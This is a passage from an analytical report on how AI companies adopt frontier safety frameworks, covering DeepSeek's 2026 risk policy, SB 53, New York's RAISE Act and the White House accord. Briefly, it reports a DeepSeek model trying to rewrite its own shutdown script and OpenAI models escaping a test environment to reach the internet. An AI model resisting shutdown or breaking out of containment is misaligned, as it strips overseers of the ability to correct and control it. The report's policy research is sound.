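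METR's comparison has two limits for this purpose. First, METR derived its nine elements from the first three frameworks, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind necessarily have all of them, and the table leaves out ideas that began with later adopters. Magic and xAI, for instance, rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most of the others. Second, METR examined only the versions in force in December 2025. Google DeepMind's version 3.0, from September 2025, covers harmful manipulation, which its first framework did not. Nvidia had included persuasion and manipulation that February, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July, also covers manipulation. The table can't show which of these, if either, influenced Google DeepMind, but comparing every version of each framework might.

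Companies that copy each other's safety frameworks can only match the best practices already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that a company that adopted all of these practices would score only 52%. Copying can't fill the gaps that the frameworks share. Most companies scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has identified yet, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their plans for preventing loss of control mostly described open research.

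### More documents from the same companies

Most of the activity in 2026 came from companies that already had frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that five developers had published new or fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Some companies added a second document. Anthropic, for example, has had a Frontier Compliance Framework since March 2026 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

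The section titles in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework, show that OpenAI based the document's structure on the EU's Code of Practice. The sections go from identifying "systemic risks" to analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable, then to safeguards, security, model reports and the allocation of responsibility. They follow the Code closely and in nearly the same order. Another section covers "critical safety incidents", a term from California's SB 53.

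A company's second framework should not count as a second adoption, but it makes it harder to trace how practices spread. If two companies' new documents have the same headings, the companies may have taken them from the same regulators rather than from each other.

DeepSeek is the clearest new adopter of 2026. Its policy is the most interesting case since the February rush because the Seoul commitments did not require DeepSeek to adopt one.

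### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its policy on 3 December 2026. 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026) confirms the date. The summary covers four kinds of risk, namely cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek describes the policy as its internal framework for assessing and managing these risks when it releases model weights and when it offers models through its website and API, which lets other software use them.

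DeepSeek published its framework 1,171 days after Anthropic, a lag more than twice as long as Meta's. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, was probably about as capable as Claude 2, the model Anthropic offered when it published its policy. On that estimate, DeepSeek's lag is somewhat shorter, at about 31 months, when measured from the release of a comparable model.

The policy assigns each candidate model a separate tier for each of the four risks. The table combines the accounts in 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, and in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

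| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, tests without guardrails, committee approval, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

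DeepSeek's new AI Technology Ethics Committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The company may also invite outside experts. If all its members work for DeepSeek, the committee is a weaker check than an independent board would be. But ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) also reports that DeepSeek strictly separates the teams that evaluate models from those that manage releases.

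DeepSeek emphasizes tests without guardrails because it lets people download its models' weights. When people use a model on DeepSeek's website, filters on its servers can block dangerous requests, but someone who downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. ChinaTechNews reports that in a recent test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek therefore approves hosted service and open weights separately, so it may offer a model online without letting people download it.

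Press accounts differ on how widely DeepSeek will test models without guardrails. 程 lists such testing as a condition for L2. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that it applies to every model whose weights DeepSeek intends to release. 刘's version would be considerably stricter, because many of DeepSeek's smaller models are likely to be L1.

This is a safety framework under the rule used here because it covers severe risks, ties safeguards to levels of capability and applies to the models DeepSeek is about to release. It also contains several of METR's nine elements, including deployment safeguards, security against the theft of model weights, internal accountability and a commitment not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The press accounts describe conditions for halting a release but none for halting development.

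### Tiers that move with rivals

Anthropic's thresholds, as METR quotes them, describe what a model could help a person do. One is whether the model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's tiers depend instead on what other companies have released. A sensible argument for this is that if anyone can already download a model that is better at hacking, DeepSeek adds little danger by releasing a weaker one.

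But the tiers shift when rivals release better models. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is L2 and needs the committee's approval. If another company then releases an open-weight model that scores 60, the DeepSeek model becomes L1, and DeepSeek no longer has to analyse it against the red lines, even though it is just as capable as before. A careless release by a rival could therefore loosen the conditions for DeepSeek's next release.

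DeepSeek has partly allowed for this. According to 程, its risk estimates must record both a model's marginal and cumulative contributions to a danger, so a series of small increases should show up. The red lines also set a limit for L2 and L3 models that does not depend on rivals. This leaves a gap at L1, because if the strongest open-weight model is already past a red line, a slightly weaker model could be past it too and still get the lightest treatment.

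OpenAI's baseline, the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem because it stays fixed, but it becomes harder to apply as fewer people remember, or can reproduce, how they worked without AI. DeepSeek's comparison is easier to make and stays current, but it makes DeepSeek's caution depend on everyone else's. DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits and leaves much to expert judgement, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it has placed a model in the right tier.

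### Where DeepSeek's rules came from

DeepSeek refers to red lines from version 2.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote together. The first version dates from July 2025, and the laboratory has been using the framework to assess models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the laboratory's assessment in February 2026.

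Concordia AI also published *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek had commissioned, a week before the policy came out. Concordia AI writes that it designed and ran the tests, that DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed on payment in advance. The "0813" suggests a version from August, so the assessment probably came too late to affect the release. It is still evidence that DeepSeek has begun to commission outside testing, whereas DeepSeek had no part in Fangcun's tests.

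Concordia AI's position resembles METR's in 2023, because each helped develop a general template that a leading developer then drew on. But METR takes no payment for its evaluations. A paid assessor that also helped write the rules its client adopted has more reason to want the arrangement to look successful, even if nobody interferes with the results.

European rules are another likely source. The Code of Practice names chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has the same four categories. DeepSeek's list differs only in leaving out radiological and nuclear risks, and it uses the European term "systemic risk". METR quotes a passage of the Code that requires companies to define risk tiers by capability and lets them also consider a model's propensities, meaning what it is inclined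 to do. 刘 reports that DeepSeek also distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that can but tends not to.

The Code and the first version of the Chinese framework both appeared in July 2025, about 16 months before DeepSeek's policy, so the dates can't separate their influence. The policy's explicit reference to the Chinese red lines is good evidence of Chinese influence on that part. The four categories could have come from either source or from OpenAI. Nothing in the press accounts points directly to Anthropic, although it may have influenced the Code and the Chinese framework. The 1,171 days between Anthropic's policy and DeepSeek's show how late DeepSeek was, but they shouldn't be read as the time it took to copy Anthropic's policy.

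DeepSeek had also made a domestic promise. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments that closely mirror those from Seoul, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei among the signatories, along with Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, which had also made Seoul commitments or would later do so. DeepSeek was conspicuously absent when a similar set of commitments came up at a conference in 2025. Its absence makes it less likely that the 2024 promise was the main reason for its policy two years later.

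Pressure within China had grown in the meantime. According to headlines in Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, in September 2026 the country's AI regulator raised concerns about loss of control and biological risks, and a standards body issued a new safety governance framework. Other Chinese companies were also becoming more careful. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, ByteDance set up a safety department, and Moonshot restricted Kimi's use for hacking. DeepSeek may have been responding to the same officials as these companies were, or to the companies themselves.

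程 and 刘 both discuss DeepSeek's policy alongside recent announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic about slowing their work for safety reasons. Some of these announcements came only days before DeepSeek published the policy. They may have affected when DeepSeek released it, but the company could hardly have written 12 pages of rules and set up a committee in that time.

DeepSeek may have been testing for frontier risks at least 14 months before it published a safety policy. In September 2025 DIGITIMES relayed a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of these risks, with no details of its scope or timing. According to DIGITIMES, experts thought that Chinese companies kept such findings private to protect the market's confidence in AI.

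DeepSeek has now promised to publish a model card with every general-purpose model. It says each card will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, summarise the results, including those from outside testers, and explain why it decided to release the model. Its next release will be the public's first chance to check whether it follows its own rules.

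## What predicts adoption

Any explanation of who adopts has to account for both DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek published a framework in December 2026, although it had made no promise at Seoul. Mistral had made the promise, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging it to publish a full framework.

The obvious candidate predictors are the law and seven company traits: capability, size, openness, home country, memberships, founders' beliefs and public scrutiny. Adoption dates are best documented for safety frameworks, so most of the counts below cover the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments. Twelve of them had a framework on METR's list by December 2025.

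### Model capability

A company needs a framework more if its models could help someone attack a hospital's network. The order of the first adoptions fits this difference in need. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the strongest models in 2023 and early 2024, and they were the first three to publish. If the twelve adopters had published in random order, the chance of these three coming first would have been 1 in 220.

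Model capability predicts the order of adoption much less well after the first few companies. Magic and Naver were the next to publish policies, ahead of Meta, although neither had a model near the frontier. DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, in January 2025 but published a policy only 22 months later. G42, whose models were weaker, published one by the end of February 2025.

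Researchers often use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, as a stand-in for capability, but it is becoming a poor one. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said compute tracks progress less closely than outsiders expect, because many recent gains came from better algorithms. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. If so, a study that ranked developers by compute would place Anthropic too low and make its early adoption look more surprising than it was.

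### Size and revenue

There is hardly any evidence among the twenty companies that size predicts adoption, although large companies have lawyers and policy staff who can write a framework, and more to lose from a scandal. Six of the eight large, established businesses (Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and Samsung) have frameworks, as do six of the other twelve companies, most of which are AI start-ups. If the twelve frameworks had been spread among the companies at random, the large ones would have had at least six of them 26% of the time.

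Size is an even worse predictor of how quickly a developer adopts. Anthropic was about two years old when it published the first framework, and Magic was a small start-up with little or no revenue. Microsoft and Amazon took about 17 months longer than Anthropic.

It is also unclear whose revenue to count. SB 53 counts a developer's revenue together with that of its affiliates. When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, xAI became part of a business with billions of dollars in revenue, but that didn't by itself enlarge its safety team. Google has owned DeepMind for over a decade, and DeepMind's frameworks may be due more to its own staff than to Google's income.

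### Open weights

A developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so it has a good reason to set strict rules before release, but also a reason to avoid rules that might forbid the release.

The first five companies with frameworks did not release the weights of their main models. Meta, then the best-known open-weight developer, published its framework 503 days after Anthropic. The pattern for model cards is nearly the reverse if a README counts as a card. Open-weight developers usually post one with their models, while companies that only offer a chatbot have no such custom. Pooling the two practices to estimate a single effect of openness would therefore average two effects that may point in opposite directions.

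### Home country

Nine of the 11 American companies have frameworks, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in favour of American companies about 4% of the time. If we add the five companies in the transparency index without Seoul commitments, and count DeepSeek's new policy, then nine of 13 American companies, one of five Chinese companies and three of seven from elsewhere have frameworks.

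A developer's country could be a proxy for many things, including law, investors, customers and how easily METR's staff can arrange a meeting. Companies from the same country can also differ. In South Korea, Naver adopted a framework and Samsung did not. In the United Arab Emirates, G42 adopted one and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, which may have given G42 an extra reason to reassure American partners, and a variable for country would not capture that connection.

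Country is especially hard to interpret as a predictor of grades in the AI Safety Index because the grading method creates part of the country effect. The Future of Life Institute writes that the ratings of the Chinese companies without frameworks largely reflect China's regulations. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D− for safety frameworks without having published one, while Mistral got an F.

### Memberships and beliefs

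Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. All six have frameworks, compared with six of the other fourteen companies. If the twelve frameworks were distributed at random, all six members would have one about 2% of the time. By this measure, membership is the best single predictor among the traits counted here.

It is less clear that membership leads companies to adopt. The Forum required members to show a commitment to safety from the start, so it attracted companies that were already inclined to write frameworks. Microsoft, a founder, still took more than 18 months after the Forum began to publish a framework, and Magic, which was not a member, published before half the members did. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch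 their own standards organisation by early 2027. They were the first three to adopt frameworks, so their membership would also result from their shared interest in safety at least as much as cause it.

Founders' stated beliefs follow a similar pattern. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This is usable evidence because they signed it before any framework existed. Statements a company makes after adopting a practice may just justify what it has already done.

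Elon Musk is the clearest case against beliefs as a predictor. He had warned about AI for years and signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, but xAI published its first draft on the day of the Seoul deadline and now has one of the lowest grades in the index. Meta, by contrast, has gone further than Mark Zuckerberg's stated views suggest. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares policy statements by five companies and finds that Zuckerberg's essay rejects review before release and does not mention outside audits. Yet Meta named outside testers for Muse Spark and has promised the White House that it will hire an auditor. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google favour audits in their statements, which fits what they do.

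Shared beliefs among leaders may matter more for new practices than for old ones. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how well the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted text after their first stage of training. He suggested that companies could use this measure, called pretraining loss, to set limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credited Pachocki and published Anthropic's own chart "in kind" on 4 December. Anthropic thus openly acknowledged following OpenAI, at most about five weeks later. The passages METR quotes from the frameworks on its list contain no acknowledgement this clear.

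### Incidents and scrutiny

Public criticism seems to make companies publish missing documents sooner. Google and xAI both published overdue model cards within weeks of complaints. Incidents may also change what a company asks of governments. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. The next month it asked California to expand the safeguards in SB 53 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

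There is less evidence that scrutiny leads to lasting safety practices. xAI had two of the industry's most widely reported scandals, when Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 and when it produced sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026. The company finished its framework six weeks after the first scandal, but its safety grade had fallen by the following summer. Outsiders had been testing DeepSeek's models since February 2025, but the company published nothing comparable to a framework for almost two years.

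Scrutiny also results partly from disclosure. The escape of OpenAI's models became news because OpenAI reported it. In a study that counted press reports of incidents, a company that hid its failures would look the same as one that had none.

### What the rules require

Law differs from the other predictors because it has a text, a start date and a definition of whom it covers. The four main sets of rules differ in all three:

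| Rules | Who is covered | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Framework and model reports to the European AI Office | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Public framework, and a public report with each covered model | 1 January 2026 |
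| New York's RAISE Act | The same two thresholds, for developers active in New York | Much the same, plus registration with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Six companies that signed | Internal safety team, outside auditor, minimum controls | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

The AI Act is binding, while the code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The code adds specifics, including a safety framework and outside evaluation, though a company can skip the outside evaluation if it cannot find a suitable evaluator or if its model is similar to one already considered safe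 enough. The European AI Office can also apply the strictest duties to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

A company that signs the code must send its framework and model reports to the European AI Office, but it has to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can therefore comply without publishing much that would show outsiders when they adopted a practice.

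SB 53 focuses on publication. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the statute, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is any company that has trained or started training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

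A large frontier developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, among them:

- thresholds for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, and the safeguards that follow
- the use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased weights
- risks from the company's own internal use of its models

The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the company materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which provides a useful dated record.

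Every frontier developer must also publish a short report on matters such as intended uses and restrictions by the time it releases a new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the part outsiders played. A system card can serve as this report. Other required reports are not published. Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

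The statute leaves the content of the rules largely to the company. For instance, a framework has to describe the company's approach to outside assessors, but the law doesn't require the company to hire one. CSIS notes that legislators added such a requirement in July 2025 and later removed it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

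New York's law now follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 27 March 2026. The law firm Davis Polk lists the main differences: developers must report critical incidents to the state within 72 hours, fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and large developers must file a disclosure statement and help fund the regulator. The state has only recently set up enforcement. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) dates the attorney general's enforcement unit to 17 November.

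Illinois has a third law of this kind, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is stricter than the other two in requiring outside evaluation.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026) summed up part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

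Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, the accord's first deadline. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have had an independent board committee review their compliance. The accord sets no deadline for completing the audits. A dated record should therefore list the hiring of an auditor and the first completed audit separately, because a company could hire an auditor and put off the audit indefinitely.

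### Documents before and after the law

SB 53 came too late to explain the first frameworks. California's governor vetoed an earlier and stricter bill in September 2024. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 the following January but did not add the publication duties until 9 July 2025, when he announced them in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. When seven companies published their frameworks in February 2025, neither bill threatened to require it. They might have expected some law eventually, but they could not have been preparing for the publication duties in SB 53.

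Legislators were following the companies. The statute says that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but that their reporting was not consistent enough. CSIS finds the same pattern across American states, where more burdensome bills failed and those that resembled existing company practice became law. The statute also requires a framework to describe how the company incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so a practice that spreads voluntarily could become one that every large developer has to address.

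CSIS calls this process coevolution, since the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups took part in writing most of the rules. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should apply SB 53, is an example of this overlap. Since working on it, one of its authors has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. It is hard to treat law as an outside force on companies when the people who shape it move between government and industry.

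The law's effect is easier to see in later documents. xAI dated its California framework 30 December 2025, two days before the law took effect. Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework on 19 December, and OpenAI added one in May 2026. By June, all five American companies in the AI Safety Index had published or updated fuller frameworks, while none of the other four companies had published a full one. If five of the nine companies had been picked at random, the chance that all five would be American is 1 in 126.

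This is good evidence that something prompted the American companies to act, but California's SB 53 is only one possible cause. European enforcement was also due to begin that August. Mistral faced the same European deadline and had published no full framework, which favours SB 53 as the explanation. But all five American companies already had a framework, and updating one is easier than writing the first.

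Ziosi and colleagues present SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for future policy, with companies designing their own practices and the state checking them. OpenAI's documents show how difficult the checking can be. In its May framework, OpenAI said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the system cards mentions the tiers. The cards use the older Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI's cards did before the law.

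The Midas Project argues that OpenAI broke the law by failing to follow its own framework. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied, and describes the newer document as explaining how its existing practices match the regulations. The complaint has merit, because the Preparedness Framework does not cover loss of control and the newer one does. Given this dispute, a study of adoption should not treat the publication of a legally required framework as evidence that the company changed how it assesses models.

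It is too early to measure the effects of New York's law and the White House accord, so December 2026 is the time to record developers' current practices as a baseline. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, so they can be compared with the companies that did. If both hire safety auditors by February anyway, the accord probably made little difference to the companies that signed. The promise to form an internal team will show little about the accord's effect on Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which have had such teams for years. It will be more informative about xAI, now part of SpaceX, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

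### Models below the threshold

Researchers can't compare covered companies with uncovered ones because nobody outside the companies knows which are covered. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is so high that a cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach it. The same cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about three days.

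In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that only three models exceeded 10²⁶, according to CSIS. They were xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between the two thresholds. (CSIS gives January 2027 as the start of SB 53, but that is New York's date. California's law took effect a year earlier.)

Kaplan's article added to the uncertainty for anyone who had assumed that the best models must be covered. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post about the disclosure, that figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. So those models fall below SB 53's threshold even under its broad way of counting.

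The law may still cover Anthropic. A company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, and according to a reply to backslashN, the most powerful Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded it. If so, Anthropic must have a framework, but the framework only has to apply to its frontier models, and only those models need a public report. The law would not require a system card for most of the Claude models of 2026.

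Anthropic usually publishes a system card for its major models even when SB 53 doesn't require one. This is some of the best evidence that SB 53 is not the reason leading companies publish system cards, though it doesn't show what the reason is. European duties might contribute, since many of these models were probably trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, but those duties mostly concern reports to a regulator.

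The same uncertainty affects the dispute over OpenAI. If GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 may not have required a risk report for them. OpenAI did not make this argument in its reply to Forlini, and it does not disclose its compute figures.

Errors about which models a law covers also make the law look weaker than it is. Suppose SB 53 raised the share of covered models with a full report by 30 percentage points. If only a third of the models a researcher coded as covered were actually covered, the measured effect would be 10 points.

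The gap matters for safety as well as research. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to burden them.

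Even the lower threshold would miss some capable models. A common approximation multiplies the parameters a model uses for each word fragment by the number of fragments in its training data, and then by six. For DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was based, this gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's later models may be larger, but compute rules in California or Europe would not have led anyone to expect its policy.

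California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered, which they currently cannot. New York may help, because companies that register there as large frontier developers will tell the state they consider themselves covered. If the state publishes the register, it would be the first official list of such companies.

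### Mistral, Meta and xAI

Mistral is evidence against the idea that regulation at home produces safer companies. It is based in the EU and signed the code of practice in 2025, yet it came last of nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, scoring 0.33 out of 4.3. Meta, which refused to sign the code that summer, now ranks fourth.

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its models in Europe, so being based there gives Mistral no heavier duties than OpenAI has. A study that coded only location would confuse it with legal reach. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before European enforcement began. Since the code mainly requires reports to a regulator, Mistral may have written documents that the institute couldn't see, but a company that cared about its public reputation for safety could still have published them. The institute writes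 that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay risks from the most advanced models, which seems a more direct explanation.

The divergence between Meta and xAI is harder to explain because the companies have so much in common. Both are American, made the Seoul commitments, published their first frameworks within a week of each other and have famous founders who control them. Between the two latest editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

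| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D− |

The index's two new indicators cannot account for Meta's lead over xAI. If the overall score is a simple average of the six domains, xAI would have needed about four more grade points in one domain to catch Meta, the difference between an F and an A. The new indicators might explain why xAI fell behind Z.ai and Alibaba, since about 1.4 more points in one domain would have kept it ahead of both. The overall scores of Z.ai and Alibaba differ by only 0.01, so their order is not meaningful.

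A change in a company's position has to be explained by something else that changed. Membership in the Frontier Model Forum can't explain it, because Meta was already a member before both editions and xAI was not. Several other things did change. Meta published a more detailed framework, moved its leading models from open to closed weights and released a long safety report with Muse Spark. xAI became part of SpaceX and stopped answering the institute's survey. Meta's move to closed weights is particularly interesting because a company that sells access to a closed model may have more reason to reassure customers, but one company's example can't show whether the move caused the change in its position.

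### How many predictors twenty companies can support

A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have ten events for each predictor in a model of this kind, so twelve adoptions support only one predictor. Some statisticians accept as few as five events per predictor, which would allow two. One predictor has to be the Seoul deadline, because seven of the twelve adoptions came in the month it fell due. The model can therefore include at most one of the seven company traits considered in this reference.

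Testing the seven traits one at a time doesn't solve the problem. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be a 30% chance that at least one looked significant at the usual 5% level. Real effects would also be easy to miss. Suppose a trait doubled the adoption rate, so that eight of the ten companies with it adopted a framework and four of the ten without it did. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 8.5% of the time, so most researchers would report no clear effect.

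The best two predictors also overlap:

| Group | Companies | With a framework |
|---|---|---|
| American, in the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 6 |
| American, outside the Forum | 5 | 3 |
| Other countries, in the Forum | 0 | – |
| Other countries, outside the Forum | 9 | 3 |

Outside the Forum, the gap between American companies and the rest shrinks: three of five American companies adopted, compared with three of nine others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No company from another country belonged to the Forum, so the data cannot show how membership would affect a company like Naver. Since every member adopted, an ordinary logit model would not give a finite estimate for the effect of membership.

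Capability, founders' warnings and early work with METR are even harder to separate, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stand out on all three. Openness and country overlap almost completely among the companies in the AI Safety Index. Now that Meta's leading models are closed, the four companies from outside the United States are also the four best known for open weights.

A researcher can separate size from capability, since Samsung is huge without being a leading developer and Anthropic was small when it became one. Comparing Mistral with American companies that sell in Europe separates location from legal reach. For most other traits, comparing pairs of similar companies is probably more informative than running a regression. Finding out why Naver wrote a framework and Samsung did not would explain more about adoption than another coefficient estimated from the same twelve dates.

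## Whether late adopters do less

Companies that adopt the same safety practice can differ widely in how much of it they adopt. Cohere and G42 each published a safety framework in February 2025, but G42's has all nine of the elements METR looks for and Cohere's has four. A theory from sociology predicts this kind of limited adoption, and predicts that it will be more common among companies that adopt late.

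### Two stages of adoption

The idea comes from a 1983 study by Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker, which traced how 167 American cities adopted civil service reform between 1880 and 1935. Under the reform, cities hired by entrance exam instead of giving jobs to political friends, and protected employees against dismissal. Cities adopted it quickly where the state required it and slowly elsewhere. Where it was voluntary, a city's characteristics, such as its size and share of immigrants, helped predict adoption at first but not later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that early cities adopted the reform because it solved a problem they had, and later ones because people had come to expect it of a properly run city.

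Part of this may be a selection effect. The cities whose characteristics favoured reform adopted first, so they were no longer among the cities that could still adopt. Cities with the same characteristics that still had not adopted probably faced some obstacle that nobody measured. That alone would make the measured characteristics look less important over time.

The hypothesis is about motives and doesn't by itself imply symbolic adoption, which means publishing a practice without carrying it out, or carrying out much less than the document suggests. John Meyer and Brian Rowan had already linked the two by arguing, in Zhu's summary, that organisations can decouple the formal structure they display from the work they do. A company has to use a framework for it to solve a problem, but publishing the document can be enough to meet other people's expectations.

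### Hospitals, chemical plants and power companies

James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell tested a version of this in 1997 with data on more than 2,700 American hospitals. The practice was total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and waste. Early adopters tended to adapt the methods to their own needs and became more efficient. Later adopters more often took the standard version, which helped their reputation more than their efficiency. So they benefited less from the practice, but they didn't necessarily put less work into it.

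Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association set up after the Bhopal disaster. Members promised to follow codes on safety and pollution, but the association had no real penalties for those who didn't. King and Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, and found that members improved more slowly. This is good evidence that companies can join a voluntary programme and do little. It isn't evidence about whether late joiners do less than early ones, because companies took on the programme as part of belonging to the association.

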